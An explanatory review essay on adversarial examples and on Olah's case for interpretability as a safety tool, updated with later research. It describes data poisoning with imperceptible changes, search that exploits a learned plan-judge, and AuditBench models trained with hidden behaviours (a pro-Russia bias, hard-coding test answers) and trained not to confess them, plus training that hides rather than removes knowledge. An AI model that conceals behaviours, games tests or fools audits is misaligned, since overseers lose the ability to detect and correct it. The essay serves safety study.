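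The fog result doesn't hold everywhere. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested networks on five sets of medical images with blur, noise, changed contrast and other corruptions. Adversarial training helped on four of the five. On one set of eye scans, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 27.7% to 60.9%. Because these figures average over many corruptions, accuracy may still have fallen on one of them. The images were also only 32 pixels wide. Whether adversarial training helps outside the laboratory probably depends on which changes a system will encounter. The researchers also found that networks could learn from adversarial changes alone in all five sets, but the tests used random labels, so Goh's worry about leakage applies.

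In a comment, Reiichiro Nakano used a robust network to make style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, work on an architecture where it usually fails.

Wallace (2019) made a more direct challenge in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, arguing that the wrong-label experiments are a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to copy an old one. The old network chose the wrong labels, so the labels carry information about it. To show that adversarial changes aren't needed for this kind of learning, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, after which it got 63.1% of test pictures right. Wallace then had it label the training pictures and discarded those it labelled correctly. A new network trained only on the remaining 18,768 mislabelled pictures got 49.7% of test pictures right.

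In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothing pictures and these digit labels, correctly classified 91% of real handwritten digits.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiments also work when the two have different architectures. They argued that it must be learning the features the old network uses, as they had hypothesized. For example, if a half-trained network labels green pictures "frog", a new network trained on its mistakes learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it classify real frogs. They also pointed out that the labels on Nakkiran's attacks were chosen to match the old network's answers, so a new network should have learned something useful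 from them if copying answers were enough, but it didn't.

This answers most of the objection. Wallace showed that learning from wrong labels isn't unique to adversarial examples, which makes the headline result less surprising. But the copied patterns worked on test pictures that neither network had trained on, and distillation alone doesn't explain why.

### Sorting the bugs from the features

Nakkiran had shown that both kinds of attack exist, but not how common each is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues tried to count them in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). They trained four more copies of each target network from different random starting weights and compared the copies' average output before and after the attack. They scaled the difference so that 0 means the average output did not change and 1 means it changed as much as it would between real pictures of the two classes.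 A low score suggests that the attack exploits a bug in the target network.

The table shows how often three networks stayed correct under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10. The figures in brackets are the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10.

| Attack size | Ordinary training | Ordinary training on robustified pictures | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% (64.3%) | – | – |
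| 3/255 | 3.7% (39.6%) | 42.2% (40.3%) | 83.2% (–) |
| 5/255 | 0.7% (14.5%) | 9.3% (30.9%) | 78.8% (42.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.7% (0.2%) | 2.0% (9.6%) | 61.6% (36.6%) |

For the ordinary network, most successful attacks of the smallest size look like bugs, but almost none do at 8/255. Exploiting a bug seems to require a smaller change than altering a shared pattern, which PGD does once the size limit allows it.

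Adversarial examples that are bugs are also easier to undo by changing the image. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured pictures attacked with Nakkiran's method, about 86% went back to their original label, while ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong label about 95% of the time.

The most informative experiment used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights that perform almost as well after small changes. At the smallest attack size, it cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average L2 change needed to alter the shared patterns stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 for an adversarially trained network. The method removed many bugs but did not fix the other weakness, as the team had predicted in its reply to Nakkiran.

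The robustified set did less well in the same paper. At 8/255, ordinary training on it produced a network with 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues had already reported a sizeable gap under weaker attacks. At 3/255, the robustified images still helped a great deal. Bugs seem unlikely to explain the gap at 8/255, because most of the successful attacks also affected the other copies. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the network had again learned fragile patterns, even from images meant to exclude them. They suggest that robust features are partly built out of fragile ones, so no choice of images can force ordinary training to use only the robust part. If so, the 2019 experiment showed that data affects robustness, but changing the data is a poor substitute for changing the training.

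The count depends on the assumption that a change that affects several networks' outputs must have altered a real pattern in the data. But the copies shared an architecture and a training method, so they could also share a defect, which the metric would count as a feature.

### Superposition as a third explanation

A defect of this kind might come from superposition, in which a network represents more learned features than it has neurons. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the main one.

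Each learned feature is a direction in the space of activation vectors. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, and the network can suppress the small errors. An attacker can make the errors add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each by only 0.05, the target rises by $100 \times 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The attacker can repeat this at every layer.

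Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a network can pack in more features when few inputs are active at a time, so they controlled superposition by varying how often inputs were active. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. However, vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest.

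For a real network, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, they could test whether robustness affects superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes the network more robust, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They couldn't measure it directly either, so they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that try to rebuild an activation vector from a few learned features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on more robust networks. PGD also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

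The missing test matters because the ResNet-18 results also fit the older explanation. If adversarial training makes a network drop fragile but useful patterns, the network has fewer features to represent, and superposition falls as a side effect. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from mislabelled adversarial examples because these contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not run that experiment. They accept that superposition may be one cause among several. The toy-network results are good evidence that superposition can cause vulnerability, but how much it contributes in real networks is still unknown.

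### What the dispute means for safety

The fixed-label result is a reason to doubt that ordinary progress in training will get rid of adversarial examples, as it might if they were all bugs. Training for accuracy tends to keep any pattern that helps predict the label. The biomedical tests of recent networks by Mouton and colleagues support this doubt. Ordinary networks scored at most 0.04% under attack, while adversarially trained ones scored between 57% and 74% but lost 2 to 12 points of accuracy on clean pictures. A developer wouldn't notice the weakness by testing on more pictures of the same kind, because the fragile patterns also predict the label in those pictures.

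Adversarial examples can be dangerous even when nobody sets out to fool a classifier. Suppose developers train a network to score another AI system's plans, and have that system search for the plan with the highest score. The search has the same effect as a deliberate attack, because it goes through a huge number of unusual plans and keeps whichever ones the network overrates. The network can be badly wrong about those plans even if it scores nearly all ordinary plans correctly.

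Developers could train several such judges separately and distrust any plan on which they disagree. How well this works would depend on whether attacks exploit bugs or features. In Nakkiran's CIFAR-10 tests, attacks built on bugs carried over to a new network less than 2% of the time, so comparing judges should catch most of them. Ordinary PGD attacks carried over 52% to 82% of the time, and judges that learned the same fragile patterns from the same data would often be wrong together. The rates for judging plans could be very different from those for small photographs, but adding more judges of the same kind is unlikely to fix a mistake they all share.

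Attackers could also use fragile patterns to corrupt training. Nakkiran noted that moving every label in the fixed-label set back one place gives the cats altered towards "deer" the correct label "cat", but should teach the network to call real cats "birds". By this argument, someone who can make tiny changes to every training picture could make the network give the shifted label 43.7% of the time. Anyone looking through the training set would see ordinary pictures with correct labels.

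## Chris Olah's case for interpretability as a route to AGI safety

Inspecting a trained network may reveal tampering that nobody can see in its training images. In 2019 Chris Olah led Clarity, OpenAI's interpretability team, and he thought researchers could learn to inspect networks well enough to help make AGI safe. Hubinger described Olah's views in a November 2019 post after a long exchange with him, and warned at the start that everything in it was Hubinger's own interpretation. Olah commented on the post that it was a "pretty accurate" description. He gave the community around Distill more credit than himself for the new ideas, and added that not everyone there shared his views on safety.

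Olah hoped to use interpretability to check networks before release, to design them deliberately, to give them feedback on how they reach their answers, and to extract what they have learned. He ranked the uses in that order. He differed from many people in AI safety mainly in believing that networks can be understood very thoroughly.

### Auditing a network before release

Before releasing a system, developers would use interpretability tools to examine what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger adds the condition that the AI isn't actively trying to deceive the tools.

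The Activation Atlas had let people find some mistakes, but only those they happened to notice. Olah's team wanted tools that would find problems reliably, and measured progress with an auditing game. One researcher alters a network, for example so that it applies the label "rifle" to any picture with both a dog and a cat. Another researcher gets only the altered network and has to use interpretability tools to work out what changed, without looking at the pictures it gets wrong.

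About a year later, Daniel Filan reviewed the post and asked how well the auditors had done since. The results now available come from language models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a hidden objective. People can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate.

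Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the behaviour into the model with either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to admit to the behaviour, using a milder or a tougher method. The auditor could chat with the model and, in most trials, use one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

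With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It had another AI write many opening passages, which the model continued as plain text. On the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, five interpretability tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the tougher training, they did 3 to 4 points worse than chat alone.

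Sometimes a tool found the right clue and the agent failed to use it. One model faked solutions to programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features in that model for the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. The agent did better with a model that opposed AI regulation. It identified that opposition in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder, compared with 1 using chat alone, but it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that didn't look inside the model.

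Unlike Olah's game, these trials required the tools to reveal more than an auditor could learn by talking to the model. The auditor was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might make better use of the clues. A more serious limitation is that the flaws were planted through narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small, readable part of a network, so naturally occurring flaws could be harder to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether the measured benefits carry over to natural behaviours.

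Olah's team was also working on ways to compare two models concept by concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a retrained language model with the same neuron in the original, and reported that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Unlike the auditor in the 2019 game, a developer checking its own model usually has the original network, but the comparison can't reveal a flaw that the original already had.

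Methods that rely only on a model's written output may also become less useful. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team now investigates real misbehaviour, including attacks by AI systems on people's computers. This avoids the problem of planted flaws, but the team is explaining failures after they happen, whereas Olah wanted to catch them before release.

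### Designing networks deliberately

Olah compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. Someone who has never seen an engineer analyse a bridge won't notice that the analysis is missing. He expected that developers who got used to understanding even part of their models would start to worry about the parts they didn't understand.

Olah gave an example in the comments. In InceptionV1, the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one place, so a designer who wanted a network to judge shapes better could add neurons there. A researcher learns little more from an ordinary experiment than whether the loss went up or down. But Olah admitted that while his team was working this out, someone else had added layers more or less at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

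The academic system also rewarded trial and error, because careers depended on conference papers with record benchmark scores. Olah founded the journal Distill so that researchers could get credit for explaining and visualising networks. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who had experience tracing circuits in living things. Distill later published his team's *Circuits* articles on the inner workings of image networks. Filan liked the journal but thought writing for it still took too much effort for the reward.

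Olah acknowledged that understanding neural networks would probably help people build more powerful ones sooner. He argued that if deliberate design worked better than trial and error, AI would advance faster, but developers would also understand what they were building. If it didn't, he thought interpretability would do little to speed up AI and would still be useful for auditing.

A commenter, Raemon, pointed out that this leaves out the case in which partial understanding is enough to build general intelligence but not enough to make it safe. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so opaque methods could probably produce it too. This is reassuring only if they would do so about as soon as methods that use partial understanding. Olah gave a better answer, arguing that deliberate design lagged so far behind trial and error that the safety benefits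 would come first. But leading researchers had told him they would care about interpretability if it gave them steps for improving their models. Interpretability research would therefore grow fastest at about the point where it began to speed up AI development.

### Feedback on how a network reaches its answers

Developers usually train a network by scoring its outputs. With good enough interpretability tools, they could also score how the network reaches them, much as a teacher asks students to show their work. This would help when a network gives acceptable answers in training for reasons that would lead to bad answers later.

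A network trained to look right to an interpretability tool may learn only to look right. Olah and his co-authors had already warned of this in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as Hubinger notes. *AuditBench* deliberately produced a similar result by training models not to confess their hidden behaviours. The models admitted the behaviours less often but kept them. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead.

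The confession training targeted what the models wrote, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to training on its internal activity. But it does show that removing a warning sign can leave the problem in place. A developer who used one interpretability tool in training would therefore need a different one for the final audit.

### Microscopes instead of agents

Olah pointed out that developers do not have to build advanced AI as an agent, a system that acts in the world, though much of AI safety research assumes they will. They could instead train a network only to predict data, look inside to find out what it had learned, and use that knowledge to make their own decisions. He called this microscope AI, crediting the term to Nick Cammarata and much of the idea to Michael Nielsen and to Shan Carter of the atlas paper. A microscope version of Google Translate, for instance, would show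 people what the network has learned about the languages instead of translating sentences for them.

Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that microscope AI is safer because it doesn't model the effects of its own outputs, which rules out deliberate manipulation. A cleaning robot, by contrast, has to model the effects of its movements. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that the process of training the microscope would also have to be safe. Byrnes agreed that nobody knew whether a safe method existed.

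Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, so he mostly bet on the other uses. If the leading group of AI developers had a long lead and excellent interpretability tools, it might be able to rely on microscopes for a while.

Filan suggested the game of Go as a test. Programs stronger than DeepMind's AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and players had learned a lot from their moves and their estimates of the chances of winning. As far as Filan knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from looking inside the programs. Researchers didn't even know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, which people already understood and could have looked for. Filan acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough.

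There is now better evidence that people can find familiar knowledge inside a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. Recognising them is easier than discovering something new, because a reader who already knows the fact can tell which concepts belong to it.

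### Could people turn a network into readable code?

Olah believed that people could translate a neural network into a program they could read if they were willing to examine every neuron. This would be the reverse of what a compiler does, which is to turn a readable program into instructions for a machine. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and people could understand it.

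Wei Dai asked what "faithful" meant, since networks work with continuous quantities and ordinary code works in discrete steps. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team, replied that the readable version should be able to replace the original without affecting final accuracy. The translator could round the network's weights and delete any that didn't affect accuracy. Goh added that people can read numerical code too, and that the team was already attempting this on a fairly sophisticated vision model.

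Accuracy alone is too weak a test for safety purposes. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks of Ilyas and colleagues differed in accuracy by only a few points on unaltered pictures, but only the adversarially trained one kept most of its accuracy under attack. A hidden flaw that appears in one picture in a million would hardly affect accuracy, so Goh's rule would let the translator delete the weights that cause it. The readable version would then look safer than the network is. A better test would also compare the two on rare inputs and under attack.

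In later years many researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the parts of a network. The results show that an approximation can fit well and still mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a test of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

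Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a network's activations. In 2025 the team made fundamental work on autoencoders a lower priority. That December, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. The failures are evidence against one method of finding a network's parts, but they don't show that the parts can't be understood.

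### The readability curve, and the return to neurons

Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again as they grow more capable. A very simple model, such as one that predicts house prices from a weighted sum, is easy to understand. Larger networks are harder because, in his view, they still lack the capacity for the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As they approach human ability, their concepts become clearer. Beyond that level, he expected the concepts to remain precise but become increasingly alien to people.

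If Olah was right, interpretability would work well at about the time AGI arrived. Hubinger thought that even the final drop in interpretability might disappear if the person interpreting the network had help from other AI systems.

The evidence for the curve was thin. Olah had found InceptionV1 more readable than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier. Both are far below general human ability, and they differ in architecture as well as accuracy. Filan also argued that familiar concepts can still be hard to find. People understand their own concepts, but neuroscientists can't recover them in detail from the brain's wiring. The *Circuits* articles explained parts of a network, but the team had inspected its weights and neurons by hand, a method Filan didn't expect to work for much larger networks.

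Olah himself gave reasons why success with vision models might not carry over to other models. Those models might use language, plan ahead, learn by reinforcement, feed their outputs back into themselves, or be too big. He answered that in 2013 many people had also thought it impossible to really understand vision models.

The most direct new evidence about the curve comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which presents its argument as a working hypothesis. In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable, though smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as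 a single neuron for many kinds of car.

This supports Olah's belief that networks learn meaningful features, but not his explanation for the dip in the curve, because the small networks' concepts were broad but not confused. It also suggests that InceptionV1 may have been more readable than AlexNet because of its design rather than its ability.

Cammarata then looked at Qwen3-32B, a language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, often with smaller related ones, and about 2–4% remained unexplained. The figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the researcher includes.

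Other researchers reached compatible results by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Bible. It adds the name "John" in both cases, since John is also the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

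*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Goh's replacement test. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron studied. The researchers then switched the neuron off and had another AI estimate its strong activations from the description alone. Using these estimates in place of the real activations repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions therefore captured a good part of what the neurons do, but they missed too much for a faithful copy, particularly if the errors add up across many neurons.

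Tigges and colleagues also removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from the specialised parts of a language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) compared models of different sizes, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token, or piece of text, and the largest needed about 286,000. The largest model used a smaller share of its neurons, but its explanation would still be about twenty times as long.

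That supports Filan's doubt about reading the code by hand, though it doesn't contradict Olah, who expected the code to be enormous. AI agents can do much of the reading, as they did for Tigges and colleagues. People would then have to check the agents' explanations, especially if the agents might share the flaws they are looking for.

Readable neurons aren't necessarily the best safety tools. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, although they needed no training of their own. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months.
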